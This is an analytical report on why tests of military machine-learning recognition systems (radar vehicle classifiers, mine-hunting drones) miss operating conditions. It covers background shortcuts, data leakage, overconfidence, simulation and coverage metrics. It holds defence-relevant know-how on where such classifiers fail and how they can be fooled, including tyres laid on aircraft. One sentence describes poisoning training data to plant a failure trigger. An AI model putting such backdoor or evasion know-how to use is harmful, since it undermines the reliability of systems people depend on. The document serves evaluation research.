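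Researchers had reason to distrust high scores on MSTAR long before neural networks achieved them. Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005, as Shaya recounts, that several recognition methods did well on MSTAR by using clutter that the training and test images shared. Later, Belloni and colleagues took a trained classifier with 98 per cent accuracy and erased the clutter from its test images. Accuracy fell to 33 per cent, compared with 27 per cent when they erased the vehicles. Some of that fall may have occurred because the classifier had not been trained on images with erased areas. A fairer test trains a separate network for each kind of erasure.

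### Accuracy with the vehicle removed

Shaya ran that test on MSTAR and on ATRNet-STAR, a dataset that Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built to replace MSTAR. ATRNet-STAR contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from a drone in five scenes and at four depression angles.

Each image patch is 128 pixels square. For the "background only" test, Shaya blacked out a square centred on the vehicle. For the "vehicle only" test, Shaya blacked out everything outside that square. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a given test, so it could not reveal which vehicles were large. Shaya applied the same masking in training and testing, and trained every network three times from different random starting points. Shaya also trained a network on only the position of the black square, to check whether a vehicle's place in the patch revealed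 its type. That network scored 5.2 per cent on ATRNet-STAR, where guessing would score 2.5 per cent.

The table gives average percentage accuracy for ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network first trained on ordinary photographs. In the last two columns, the network trained on ATRNet-STAR's two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The new scenes were a city, a factory and woodland.

| What the network saw | MSTAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
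|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole patch | 99.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 30.8 |

In the MSTAR background test, a black square covered the central 96 × 96 pixels and left a frame of ground only 16 pixels wide. The network correctly identified the hidden vehicle from that frame nearly three times out of four, compared with one time in ten for guessing.

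In ATRNet-STAR, a strip of ground can identify a vehicle probably because of how the images were collected and split. Liu and colleagues moved the vehicles only occasionally, because moving them took time and money, and their standard test splits the images at random. Views of one parked vehicle from neighbouring directions can therefore end up in both the training and the test set, and a network can do well by recognising the parking place. Nobody outside the MSTAR programme can say why the ground identifies vehicles in that dataset, because the relevant details of the collection are not public.

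Another possible explanation is that the square left the tip of the shadow visible. At 15° a lorry 3 metres tall casts a shadow about 11 metres long, while the square on ATRNet-STAR reached only 5 or 6 metres from its centre, if a pixel covers roughly the dataset's resolution. But shadow tips should also have helped in new scenes, at least where clutter did not obscure them, and the background-only network scored just 6.9 per cent there. Most of the cue must therefore have been specific to the original scenes.

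When Shaya removed the background from images of new scenes, accuracy rose from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent, with gains in the city, the factory and the woodland. This is the best evidence that the network had relied on the background, because removing it would otherwise have made little difference.

The background explains only part of the failure. The vehicle-only network scored 94.7 per cent in the training scenes, but its score fell by 64 percentage points in new ones. Its images still contained some background, because the median vehicle fills only about a third of the visible square. Layover from trees and shadows from buildings also change the echoes of the vehicle itself, which masking cannot correct.

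### Which changes do the most damage

Liu and colleagues had already published baseline results for ten recognition methods on ATRNet-STAR. In each test they changed one condition between training and testing:

| Change from training to test | Best method (per cent) | Worst method (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.4 | 76.4 |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2 | 60.9 |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 84.6 | 49.0 |
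| Depression angle, from 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1 | 21.8 |
| Scene, from simple to cluttered | 33.6 | 12.9 |
| Azimuth, from one sixth of the circle to the rest | 29.0 | 14.9 |

A model can tolerate some changes to the sensor. The best method's score fell by about 7 points with a new frequency band, but by more than 50 with a new angle or scene.

SARATR-X, a model first trained on a large collection of radar images, scored highest in the random split, at 96.4 per cent, but only 19.5 per cent in new scenes. HDANet scored highest in new scenes, although it came fifth in the random split. It is also trained to separate the vehicle from its surroundings, which may have made background cues less useful as shortcuts. In woodland it scored 27.6 per cent, against 4.2 per cent for ConvNeXt.

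Shaya then looked more closely at depression angle. In real systems the angle is usually known, and each image is compared with a reference library, but such libraries have gaps. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of the four angles and tested them at the angles left out. Each network had 230 images per vehicle type, however many angles they covered, so differences in accuracy could not come from the amount of data.

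Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39 per cent at 30° and 26 per cent at 45°. These averages hide a wide spread, as the results for networks with a single training angle show (figures on the diagonal are for held-back images at the training angle):

| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0 | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
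| 30° | 58.5 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | 89.2 | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | 82.8 |

A 15° change in angle reduces accuracy far less between 30° and 45° than between 45° and 60°. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the main bright points change fastest at steep angles. Geometry supports this for layover, but shadows change most at shallow angles, so layover and the bright points are the more likely causes. The smallest gap in the data is 15°, so the results do not show how accuracy falls over the first few degrees, which include the 2° gap in MSTAR's standard test.

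### When a library is only partly complete

A library might contain steep-angle images of most vehicles but not all, perhaps because the enemy seldom parks some of them in the open. To imitate this, Shaya trained networks on all 40 vehicle types at 15° but only 30 of them at 60°. Adding the 60° images of those 30 types made the other ten harder to recognise at that angle. Recognition of the ten fell to 9.0 per cent, from 22.4 per cent when the training set had no 60° images of any vehicle.

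The network probably learned another shortcut. Every training image that looked like a 60° view showed one of the 30 types, so the network came to treat that look as evidence for those types and against the other ten. In the test, it assigned 89.5 per cent of the images of the other ten types to one of the 30, which accounts for about 98 per cent of its errors on those ten. It classified 69 per cent of the images of the 30 types correctly at the same angle. A user who checked it only on those 30 types would see it work fairly well at 60° and would have no hint of the problem with the other ten.

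The effect was smaller when the two angles were closer. When the networks learned all types at 15° and 30 of those types at 45°, accuracy on the missing types fell from 41.0 to 28.7 per cent. With training at 30° and testing at 45°, it fell from 71.0 to 68.6 per cent. Shaya tried only three pairs of angles.

These percentages do not transfer directly to a military system. ATRNet-STAR contains civilian vehicles, and the task is to name one of 40 types, some of them very similar. Mistaking one small car for another counts as an error, although the difference might not matter to a targeting cell. Shaya's networks also received a ready-made patch containing one vehicle, so the experiments leave out the earlier stage of finding vehicles in a large image. Liu and colleagues tested detectors, which must locate a vehicle as well as name it, and the best detection score fell from 95.5 to 37.2 when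 the scene changed. They collected most of their images at night, in light wind and without rain or snow, so even this much more varied dataset provides almost no evidence about radar recognition in winter.

### Why confidence stays high

Users might expect a model to become less sure of itself in strange conditions. But a classifier's percentage measures something narrower than users tend to assume. The model first computes a raw score z for each class and then usually converts the scores with the softmax function:

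p(class k) = exp(z_k) / sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j.

Suppose the vehicle tool gives a patch raw scores of 5 for tank, 1 for personnel carrier and 0 for lorry. The formula turns these into 97.6 per cent for tank. Raw scores of −5, −9 and −10 would give the same result, because only the differences between scores count. The percentage therefore measures how far tank leads the other classes on the list, not how much the patch resembles any tank the model has seen.

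Training also tends to widen the lead, because the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, even for images the model already classifies correctly. Doubling the scores in the example to 10, 2 and 0 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the figure for tank to 99.96 per cent. No training image teaches the model to keep the lead small in snow, and a shortcut can make it large. If a tank stands on ground that the model associates with lorries, the model can score "lorry" well above the other classes and report a high percentage for it.

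Engineers can calibrate a model's confidence scores so that about 90 per cent of the answers marked 90 per cent are right. They do this with held-back images, usually from the same collection as the training data. Shaya's ConvNeXt was right 96.8 per cent of the time in its training scenes, so a well-calibrated version would report an average confidence of about 97 per cent there. In new scenes its accuracy was 74 points lower. Its average confidence would have had to fall by the same amount for it to stay calibrated, and the adjustment does not make that happen.

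Confidence may still fall somewhat on unfamiliar images, and some monitoring methods use such falls as a warning. It is unknown how far confidence fell in the radar experiments. Shaya calls the partial-library errors confident, but the experiment counted the vehicle labels the network produced and did not measure its confidence. The Air Force's 2021 test is the plainest public example of confident error. In that test, a program was about 90 per cent confident in answers that were mostly wrong.

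### Would larger models or more data solve the problem?

Many of the networks in these experiments are small by current standards. In other fields, very large models first trained on huge collections of unlabelled images have performed better under new conditions, so it is reasonable to expect the same of radar.

Inkawhich (2025), in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, tested general vision models on radar images at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. One comparison used models trained on ordinary images, with no further training on radar, and gave each test image the label of the most similar training image. In ATRNet-STAR's new scenes, a model with 86 million parameters scored 6.2 per cent and one with 6.7 billion scored 6.3 per cent. Inkawhich then retrained several smaller models on the labelled radar images, and the best version of each scored between 22 and 27 per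 cent. Inkawhich did not retrain the largest model, so greater size may still help after retraining.

Prior training on radar images does not solve the problem either. Shaya repeated the masking tests with SARATR-X, which had already been trained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched ConvNeXt on whole MSTAR patches, at 99.1 per cent, but scored 79.2 per cent with the vehicle removed, 6 points more than ConvNeXt. On ATRNet-STAR the difference was 4 points. In new scenes, removing the background raised SARATR-X's score from 16.8 to 26.1 per cent. Shaya suggests that training SARATR-X to fill in hidden parts of images taught it a good deal about terrain texture, but no experiment has tested this. Shaya used a single training recipe and had to enlarge the patches to fit the model, so the exact differences may not be reliable.

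Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SARATR-X-v2*, designed a newer radar model to ignore speckle, the random grain in radar images that changes from one pass to the next. In one comparison, with a single labelled example per MSTAR vehicle, their pretraining method raised accuracy from 71.7 to 93.4 per cent. But they acknowledge that they have not shown that the model is robust to new sensors, resolutions, viewing geometry or changes over time, and that they addressed calibration only indirectly. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, trained another model on more than 360,000 radar images. They also caution that what a classifier learns under one set of conditions may not carry over to others.

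More data help greatly when they include the missing condition. Inkawhich's best result in new scenes, 47.6 per cent, came from a model whose prior training included unlabelled ATRNet-STAR images from all the scenes. Some of those images were also in the test set, which would normally disqualify the result. Inkawhich defends it as realistic, because an operator could train a model on unlabelled images from a new area before using it there. An armed force could do this after its first flights over a region, but the method would not help on the first flight after snowfall.

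Adding more data from conditions already in the training set helps much less. Shaya's ConvNeXt trained on about 9,000 images taken at 15° and scored 54.6 per cent at 30°, 41.0 at 45° and 22.4 at 60°. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt on about 24,000 images at 15°, and it scored 63.2, 45.1 and 21.3 per cent. Their training settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but more than doubling the data seems to have helped at the nearest angle and not at all at the farthest. Adding training angles without adding images did not help Shaya's networks. At a gap of 15°, average accuracy was 57.9 per cent with one training angle and 56.3 per cent with three, because each extra angle took images away from the most useful one. A larger training set might change that, but Shaya did not test one.

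Artificial images can fill some of the gap. Eker and colleagues used generative models to turn colour pictures from the low-altitude dataset into imitation infrared. Adding these and greyscale copies to the training data raised the detector's score from 25.6 to as much as 41.6, still well below the 52.3 it reached with real infrared images. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites self-driving car research by Sakaridis and colleagues, who found that training on foggy images helped detection more than removing the fog from each picture.

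All these remedies depend on someone knowing which condition is missing. A developer who has not thought of snow will not generate snowy images. Eker and colleagues could imitate low-altitude infrared because they already had colour pictures from the right height, with the vehicles marked, but a developer who has thought of snow may still be unable to get snowy images of an enemy's newest launcher. If the developer adds winter images only of the vehicles that are easy to photograph, the partial-library effect could make that launcher even harder to recognise.

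## Why do test scenarios leave out conditions that occur in operation?

Snow can be missing from a test even though nobody decided to leave it out. This can happen when officials write the requirement, planners book a range, a crew postpones a flight or developers divide up their data. Other conditions arise only after the test, when an enemy changes its equipment or an engineer updates the software.

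### From requirement to report

In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) describe DoD's usual test process as five steps: planning, developing detailed tests, running them, analysing and reporting the data, and making a decision. Suppose the vehicle tool, which its developers intend for year-round use in temperate terrain, goes through these steps.

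In planning, officials turn the requirement into measures, such as identifying 90 per cent of vehicles correctly, but they may not specify the weather in which those measures apply. Before trials of a remote mine-hunting system planned for 2007, the Pentagon's operational test office noted in *AN/WLD-1(V)1 RMS* that the requirements document did not detail the conditions under which the required search performance applied.

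Planners then write scenarios. The same office, DOT&E (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), wants them to start from "mission threads", which are step-by-step accounts of how a force carries out a mission, and from the "anticipated operating environment". DOT&E's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) acknowledges that both keep changing. They have years to change before a system is fielded, since 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Patriot's designers, for example, had planned for a mobile war in Europe, but the Army used it from fixed sites in Saudi Arabia.

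For the vehicle tool, the planners book an aircraft and a range for the summer, when more days are fit for flying. If there is a storm, the crew waits for it to pass. Analysts average the results of the flights that took place, and the official who decides on fielding sees a score of 94 per cent. A careful reader could work out from the flight dates, but not from the score, that the radar was never tested in snow.

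The testers may not know about the gap either. Seif and colleagues point out that the company often owns the training data and DoD may have no access to it. Testers who cannot see that the training images were all taken in summer have no particular reason to insist on a winter trial. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) report in *Trustworthy Autonomy* that proprietary restrictions had already made several systems opaque to their testers. They also report that when DoD's AI centre once asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI, none said yes, although by the centre's own count several hundred did.

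### Ranges, seasons and stand-in enemies

The Navy wanted Knifefish, an underwater drone, to search for mines in shallow waters throughout the world. Machine-learning software analyses the drone's sensor data once it is back on board. In May 2019, Navy operators ran 12 missions in two areas near the entrance to Boston harbour, and DOT&E judged the testing adequate for its objectives (*Knifefish UUV*, 2019). But the developers had trained and tuned the software in similar areas, and the tests used only a few types of practice mine, which the developers had also used. DOT&E therefore could not assess how Knifefish would perform in unfamiliar waters, against other mines or among harmless objects that look like mines.

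DOT&E recommended more tests in new environments. In fiscal 2023, it still listed Knifefish as under development. Few public test reports describe so clearly what the testers left untested.

Bad weather tends to interrupt trials instead of becoming part of them. In November 2019 the Navy tested a drone boat for sweeping mines off southern Florida. DOT&E (2020) reported that high seas limited the boat's operations and used up scarce test time, so the testers shrank the operating area to shorten each mission. This let them complete every planned mission, but the mission count doesn't show that the trial avoided some of the conditions a navy can expect to meet.

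The Navy has since sent other mine-hunting equipment to the Middle East. Ethan Connell, an analyst at George Mason University, told Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026) that the Navy had tested it in clear water off southern California, where it sometimes overcounted mines and sometimes undercounted them. He doubted that it would do better in the murky Strait of Hormuz, where Iran had reportedly begun laying mines that March. One of the detectors uses a laser, and murky water scatters light. Mike Sparks, a retired minesweeper commander, expected the new equipment to succeed, as had systems he used in Iraqi rivers that were not designed for rivers. Equipment may work in conditions nobody tested, but the Navy would be finding out whether this equipment does while hunting real mines.

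Test ranges are also short of realistic stand-ins for enemy forces. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* lists safety, security, cost and logistics as limits on live testing. It calls for more movable replicas of enemy air-defence vehicles, with the right radar reflections, coatings, camouflage and decoys. The Army has no fighter aircraft of its own to represent enemy fighters when it tests whether air-defence sensors can identify them. Secrecy can restrict a trial even when the equipment is available. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective’* reports that testers could not take the fighter's warning and jamming system to its limits, partly because the range could not support it and partly because the Air Force did not want to reveal the system's capabilities in the open.

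Recorded data have the same limits as the trials that produced them. *YOLOatr* reports that the US Army's public infrared collection, which many researchers use to test vehicle recognition, shows vehicles in a desert. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the Army recorded it in 2006, with vehicles driving in rough circles in front of a slightly raised camera. The recordings therefore show the vehicles from every side, but against very few backgrounds.

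### One collection, split at random

Even when developers collect varied data, splitting it at random can produce a test set that closely resembles the training set. Suppose a drone films a road at 30 frames a second, and a developer shuffles the frames and puts 70 per cent in the training set and 30 per cent in the test set. The probability that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. The other 91 per cent of test frames each have at least one nearly identical frame in the training set, taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later.

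Engineers call this data leakage. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), a developer of car-vision software described pooling the images from all vehicles and splitting them 70/30 at random, and four others gave similar accounts. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) reports that 66 of the 103 test images in one release of a mountain-rescue dataset were exact copies of training images.

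The clearest account of the mechanism comes from Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, which deals with software that identifies drones by their radio signals. Developers usually cut a few long recordings into many short segments. All segments of a recording show the same drone and share the same background of Wi-Fi and other signals, so a classifier can recognise the recording instead of the drone. Shulman models a segment as

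x = m + v + e,

where m depends on the type of drone, v is a fingerprint shared by every segment of one recording, and e is random noise. In a simulated experiment with two drone types, Shulman made m so weak that the best possible classifier would be right about 65 per cent of the time on a new recording. Only the strength of the fingerprint, relative to the noise, then varied:

| Strength of fingerprint | Accuracy, random split (per cent) | Accuracy, whole recordings held out (per cent) |
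|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8 | 61.7 |
| 1 | 90.3 | 56.6 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 49.7 |

When the fingerprint is strong, a classifier that does no better than chance on new recordings can still get a perfect score on the random split. The experiment had 19 features that carried the fingerprint and only 16 recordings, so even a simple linear classifier could separate the two groups of recordings, whichever drone each one contained.

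Real data gave a similar result. Shulman used a public dataset with four recordings of each of two drone types. The identification score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when the data were split at random. It fell to 0.46, about the level of guessing, when whole recordings were held out.

Leakage does not always inflate scores this much. According to Shulman's analysis, it inflates them most when there are few recordings, the recordings are easy to tell apart, and the real task is hard. Venkat and Anjali's small detector found 32.7 per cent of people in thermal drone images with the published split and 12.3 per cent when they held out whole blocks of consecutive frames, though they do not attribute the entire fall to leakage. *EchoHawk* (2026) reports that the detection rate of an acoustic drone detector fell from 0.937 to 0.875 at a fixed false-alarm rate. In *Monitoring Unplanned Construction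 Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026), the average score fell only from 0.913 to 0.903 when the researchers kept each scene on one side of the split.

MSTAR has a related weakness, even though its training and test sets are not split at random. The images in both sets share backgrounds and almost all their azimuth angles, as *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes.

The usual remedy is to hold out whole flights, sites or days. This would stop the vehicle tool's model from scoring well by recognising a parking place, but it would not reveal the problem with snow, because a held-out flight from July would also show summer conditions. Developers can also hold out a condition, as YOLOatr did by training at short range and testing at long range, but only if their data includes that condition.

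### What simulated radar images can add

Simulation lets developers create conditions they never recorded. Two studies funded by the French defence ministry measured how well this works for radar by training recognition models only on simulated images and testing them on real images from MSTAR. The researchers took 3D models of the ten vehicles from the internet and did not adjust them to match the real ones, since an armed force would rarely have the details of an enemy's equipment.

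In the second study, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) varied the simulated ground. Radar pulses bounce between a vehicle and the ground beside it, so the ground changes the vehicle's own echo.

| Ground in the simulated training images | Accuracy on measured images (per cent) |
|---|---|
| No bounces between ground and vehicle | 77.9 |
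| Flat ground | 79.4 |
| One of nine rough surfaces | 82.3 to 86.4 |
| All nine rough surfaces mixed | 86.5 |

Averaging five of the mixed-ground models raised accuracy to 87 per cent. The simulator produced 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card, so this kind of variety takes little time to generate.

Models trained on measured MSTAR images reach about 99 per cent accuracy, but they can use the background that the training and test images share. Simulated training images do not contain that background.

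Simulated images are less reliable as a test. When the researchers tested the mixed-ground models on simulated versions of the MSTAR test images, average accuracy was 93.6 per cent, about 7 points higher than on the real images, even though they had distorted the simulated ones to make them harder. A developer with no measured images would have overestimated the models' accuracy.

As far as the researchers know, all the vehicles in MSTAR's measured images stood on the same field, so the images also leave out variation in ground type. In simulated tests, models trained on one type of ground lost 3.7 points on average on other types, but nobody can check that figure against MSTAR.

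Engineers validate a simulator by comparing its output with measurements, and the choice of comparison matters. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulated images were hard to tell from measured ones by eye. The brightness and statistics of the ground matched closely, but the vehicles' echoes differed. The researchers therefore also judged two simulators by the accuracy of the models trained on their images. With the same 3D vehicles and training method, accuracy on measured images was 80.6 per cent for one simulator, 86.4 per cent for the other and 87.9 per cent for both together. The team reports similar results from a blind trial with another radar and other targets, using images it had not seen during development.

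Good results can also depend on unusually favourable conditions. Both studies describe earlier methods that reached almost 95 per cent accuracy on a dataset whose makers had carefully matched each simulated vehicle to the real one. In a slightly less favourable set-up, accuracy fell to 66 per cent.

DoD requires formal approval, called accreditation, before testers rely on a simulation for a particular purpose. DOT&E lists the lack of adequate accredited simulations with well-documented limits among the five main problems in assessing US missile defence. It also says that live data must accompany digital models, to validate and update them. For the vehicle tool, simulated snow therefore cannot entirely replace winter flights. But checking a simulator takes far fewer flights than collecting a full training set. The French researchers concluded that measured images were more useful for adjusting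 and validating than for training.

### What changes after the test

By August 2023, Russian crews had laid car tyres across the wings of bombers at Engels air base, as a satellite picture in The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* shows. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models would have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings, according to The Defense Post (2024), but gave no figures for the size of the effect. A test set from 2022 is unlikely to have included the tyres, which the crews could add without advanced technology.

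DOT&E reports that rival powers develop weapons faster than DoD can produce validated, detailed models of them, even though its threat specialists improved 77 representations of new and emerging threats and targets in fiscal 2025. An attacker can also tamper with training data so that a model fails only when its input contains a chosen trigger, and the National Academies consider it infeasible to test every possible trigger.

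Dirty sensors, software updates and new data feeds also change the system itself. If a targeting cell connects the vehicle tool to a second type of radar drone, the old test score may not apply to half of its images. Retraining is a larger change because it can alter the model's answers even on images it used to classify correctly.

Model compression is easier to overlook because it is meant to leave the model's answers unchanged. To fit a model onto a small computer, engineers may store each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32, or delete parameters that seem to contribute little. Both methods shift the raw scores slightly. If "tank" leads "carrier" by 4 points, a shift of 0.2 doesn't change the answer, but if snow has reduced the lead to 0.1, the same shift can reverse it. Engineers will miss this if they check the compressed model only on the original test images and those images contain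 no snow.

### Overlooked conditions and accepted gaps

Conditions that testers overlook need a different remedy from those they know about but leave untested. The engineers at Thule apparently overlooked the moon, whereas DOT&E knew and reported that Knifefish had not been tested in unfamiliar waters.

Testers can close a gap they know about if they have the money and time, for example by paying for winter flights or hiring a range in another climate. If they cannot afford that, they can narrow the permitted use. The vehicle tool's developers could remove winter from its operational design domain until somebody has tested it in winter, and tell the crews about the restriction.

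A larger budget does little to help test for conditions that nobody has thought of, because planners would spend it on more of the scenarios they already have. It helps more to bring in people with other knowledge, such as radar operators, meteorologists and specialists who play the enemy, and to learn from early use. Porter and colleagues recommend building data recorders into these systems so that testers can also study what happens in exercises and on missions.

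The Patriot clock error of 1991 fits neither description well, because officials knew about the error but misjudged how long crews ran their batteries. Asking the crews about their running times might have helped more than another trial.

Testers respond to criticism of their scenarios by saying that no test suite can include everything. For radar images of vehicles, Camus and colleagues consider it infeasible to measure every combination of conditions. Seif and colleagues therefore endorse a risk-based approach, in which testers concentrate on the conditions where failure is most likely or would do most harm. Porter and colleagues add that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. They would start these systems on the least risky tasks under supervision, as hospitals do with junior doctors. The vehicle tool might begin by sorting images for analysts while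 it records which vehicles it would have recommended for attack. If those recommendations proved sound, commanders could start to use them.

The testers are right that completeness is impossible, and a risk-based plan should cover something as predictable as winter. But somebody has to estimate how likely each condition is, and that estimate can repeat the mistake in the original scenarios. Officials who believed that crews ran Patriot for only a few hours could easily have left the endurance test out of a risk-based plan. Supervised use can reveal conditions that no planner listed, but only if they occur during the supervised period. If the vehicle tool enters supervised service in June and commanders start to rely on its recommendations in September, that period will not have included snow.

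## How is the coverage of a test suite measured?

Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions, or combinations of conditions, that a test suite contains. A figure of "90 per cent coverage" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which set was used. If the vehicle tool's testers list three bands of depression angle and fly at all three, they have full coverage of that list, even if every flight took place in July. If they then add ground conditions, including snow, to the list, their coverage falls although the flights are the same.

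Engineers call the items on such a list factors, and the values each can take levels. A list for the vehicle tool might look like this:

| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ground surface | dry, wet, frozen, snow | 4 |
| Surroundings | open field, road, tree line, farmyard, town | 5 |
| Side of the vehicle in view | front, rear, left, right | 4 |
| Jamming | absent, present | 2 |
| Depression angle | 15–25°, 25–35°, 35–45° | 3 |
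| Concealment | none, netting, branches | 3 |

A full combination takes one level of each factor, so there are 4 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 1,440 full combinations.

### Partition coverage

The most direct measure treats each full combination as a box and counts the boxes that contain at least one test:

partition coverage = boxes with at least one test / all boxes.

Measuring coverage of a continuous factor such as depression angle requires dividing it into bands, and the result depends on the bands chosen. A flight at one depression angle covers the whole range from 15° to 45° if that range is a single band, but only a thirtieth of it if each band is one degree wide.

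*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, 2026) applies this measure to VerticalCAS, experimental software that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The paper divides the altitude difference into 100 bands, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60. The software also takes account of its previous advice, which has nine possible values. The combinations of these give 55,296,000 boxes.

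The researchers then removed boxes they considered unnecessary. They dropped the other aircraft's vertical speed, because that aircraft always flew level in their simulations, and the previous advice, because it does not describe the geometry of an encounter. This left 192,000 boxes. They also removed boxes for encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, or were too far apart in altitude to come close in the time left. For example, an aircraft climbing at the maximum rate of 3,200 feet a minute gains about 530 feet in ten seconds. After these removals, 76,416 boxes remained.

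Earlier simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but those rows fell into only 2,001 of the remaining boxes, or 2.6 per cent. The bunching is unsurprising because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, but the number of rows alone would have made them seem much more thorough. The method also lists every empty box, and engineers can turn each one into a new scenario.

Most of the reduction came from dropping the two factors, a step that is easier to dispute than the arithmetic about climb rates. If the software gave bad advice only after one particular earlier advisory, the tests could miss that case without leaving a box empty. A full box is also limited evidence because, as Stefani and colleagues point out, a single row fills it whether or not the software behaved correctly there.

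### Combinatorial coverage

Few test programmes can afford 1,440 separate trials. Combinatorial coverage counts smaller combinations, of t factors at a time:

t-way coverage = t-way combinations in the suite / t-way combinations possible.

A pair combines one level from each of two factors, such as snow with a tree line. Ground surface and surroundings give 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and adding up the pairs for all 15 ways of choosing two factors gives 181. The same sum for three factors at a time gives 819 triples.

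| What the suite must contain | Number | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every level | 21 | 5 |
| Every pair | 181 | 20 |
| Every triple | 819 | at least 80 |
| Every full combination | 1,440 | 1,440 |

Covering every pair takes at least 20 tests, because each test contains only one of the 20 pairs of ground surface and surroundings. Twenty well-chosen tests are enough. But each test contains only 20 triples, so a suite of 20 tests covers at most 400 of the 819 triples and leaves more than half untested, even if it covers every pair.

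The case for testing small combinations of parameters comes from research on conventional software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) between 1999 and 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two parameters triggered most failures, and that nearly all failures involved six or fewer. NIST warns that testing all pairs is not enough, and recommends testing combinations of four to six parameters for very strong assurance. The same pattern may not hold for neural networks, because engineers wrote the conventional programs rule by rule, while a neural network combines thousands of pixels at once.

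A smaller version of the vehicle tool's list shows how a failure can escape. These four tests contain all 12 pairs of three factors with two levels each:

| Test | Ground | Depression angle | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bare | Shallow | None |
| 2 | Bare | Steep | Netting |
| 3 | Snow | Shallow | Netting |
| 4 | Snow | Steep | None |

Suppose the model can recognise a tank from any one of three cues: its shadow, the bright points on its hull, or the echo that bounces between hull and ground. A steep angle shortens the shadow, netting dims the bright points, and snow weakens the echo. Every test leaves at least one cue usable, so the model passes all four tests. It then fails on a netted tank in snow seen from a steep angle, a combination that no test contained.

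Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, quote an account of a car whose sensors missed street signs, lane markings and even pedestrians because of the combination of the car's shifting angle, rain and the direction of the sun.

Pair coverage is still much better than checking each factor separately. Shaya's partial radar library contained every vehicle type and both depression angles, but only 70 of the 80 pairs of type and angle. Counting the pairs would have identified beforehand the ten vehicles that the network largely failed to recognise.

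A large suite can also have gaps. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, examined 7,489 tests of spacecraft software with 82 variables, most of which had only two values. For 18 per cent of the pairs of variables, the tests lacked at least one combination of values.

Readers also need to know which version of the measure a coverage figure uses. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) gives a toy dataset of four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl) with three factors: whether the animal has hair, bears live young, and lives in the ocean or the woods. The dataset contains 10 of the 12 possible pairs of values, so its coverage is 83 per cent. Kuhn and colleagues also use a stricter count, the share of factor pairs for which every combination of values is present. By that count, the dataset's coverage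 is 33 per cent.

One of the two missing pairs is an animal with hair that does not bear live young. A tester might well delete this pair as impossible, and the absence of a platypus from the suite would then never count as a gap. Testers have to remove impossible combinations, because otherwise no suite could reach 100 per cent, but the removal depends on their knowledge, just as the original list did.

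### Set-difference coverage

A test suite can contain most of the possible combinations and still lack the ones a unit is about to meet. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore defined a measure that compares two collections of data directly. For a new area T and an existing dataset S:

set-difference coverage = t-way combinations in T but not in S / t-way combinations in T.

The score ranges from 0, when S already contains everything found in T, to 1, when the two have nothing in common. Despite the measure's name, a higher score means a larger gap. The vehicle tool's developers could use it to compare their summer images with the first images from a winter deployment, or their training set with their test set.

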